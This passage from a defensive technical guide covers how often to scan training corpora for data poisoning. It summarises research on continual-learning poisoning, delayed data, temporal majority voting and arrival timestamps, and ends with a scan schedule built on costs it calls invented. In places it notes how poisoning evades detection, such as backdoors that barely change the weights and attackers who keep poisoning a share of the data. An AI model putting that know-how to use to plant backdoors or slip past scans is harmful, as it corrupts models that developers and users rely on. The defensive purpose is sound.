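*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) proposes a similar procedure for models that learn a series of tasks. The procedure saves the weights before each task, tests the model afterwards, and restores the old weights if the test indicates poison. The test measures how quickly the difference between the old and new weights grows as more layers are included in the comparison. The threshold comes from a task known to be clean. A backdoor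 that changes the weights only slightly might pass, so the developer should keep versions saved well before the last full scan.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) suggests holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false positive rate reliably, and stopping training if the rate is too high. In the feedback corpus, a day's hold would collect 40,000 examples, enough to notice a sudden rise in flags that would be hard to see in a single batch. But the model would then learn from the previous day's interactions. Cursor wants fresh data because it trains on responses to the current version, so a day's delay would defeat much of the purpose of frequent updates.

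Checking each update works best against occasional attacks. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied methods that limit how far each new task can move a model's weights. They proved that comparing consecutive updates can keep training on course if the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, however severely. If the attacker keeps poisoning a constant share of the tasks, no method of this type can guarantee success when the poison shifts the data in a consistent direction or can be arbitrarily strong.

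These proofs concern general damage to a model in a simplified setting, so they do not show whether such checks would find a backdoor. They do suggest that a developer who keeps finding poison from the same accounts should block those accounts rather than rely on more frequent scans.

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) is the closest work to a study of scan frequency. It measures an attack by its earliness, which is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration, which is the time between its first and last poisoned examples. The attacker can add any number of examples but cannot falsify their dates. The benchmark uses 191,939 news headlines from 71 months and simulates a developer updating a classifier every month.

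Their defence trains a separate model on each recent period and takes a majority vote. Suppose nine models, each trained on a different month, agree on a headline's category. An attack that began in the last four months can change at most four votes, so the other five still form a majority, however much poison those four months contain. If each model trained on two months of data, one poisoned month could affect two models.

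This approach would be expensive for large language models, and voting works less well for long written answers than for categories. But recording when each example arrived costs little. If a scan finds that an attack began on Tuesday, the developer can restore the last model version trained before then and check everything that arrived since. The arrival date should come from the developer's own systems, because a supplier could put a false date in the file.

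### A schedule for the three corpora

The two-day interval in the schedule below follows from the invented costs, so a developer would need to recalculate it with their own figures. The pretraining interval assumes two runs a year. The events that trigger a scan do not depend on these numbers.

| Corpus | Triggering event | Interval | Scan type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased set | Delivery | None | Full scan; record hashes |
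| Purchased set | New detector, or new base model if the detector depends on it | None | Full scan with the affected detectors |
| Purchased set | Start of a fine-tuning run | Four times a year | Hash check; pre-training-run scan of the frozen mixture |
| Feedback corpus | Arrival of a batch | About every 36 minutes | Incremental scan with rules and a language-model judge |
| Feedback corpus | Start of an update | Every five hours | Pre-training-run scan of the frozen batches |
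| Feedback corpus | None | A random moment in every two-day period | Full scan that compares batches |
| Feedback corpus | New detector, or new base model if the detector depends on it | None | Full scan with the affected detectors |
| Web crawl | Release of an archive | Monthly | Incremental scan of new and changed pages after cleaning |
| Web crawl | New cleaning rules | None | Incremental scan of newly admitted pages |
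| Web crawl | New detector | None | Random sample first; full scan if it finds poison |
| Web crawl | Start of a pretraining run | Twice a year | Hash check; pre-training-run scan of the frozen dataset |
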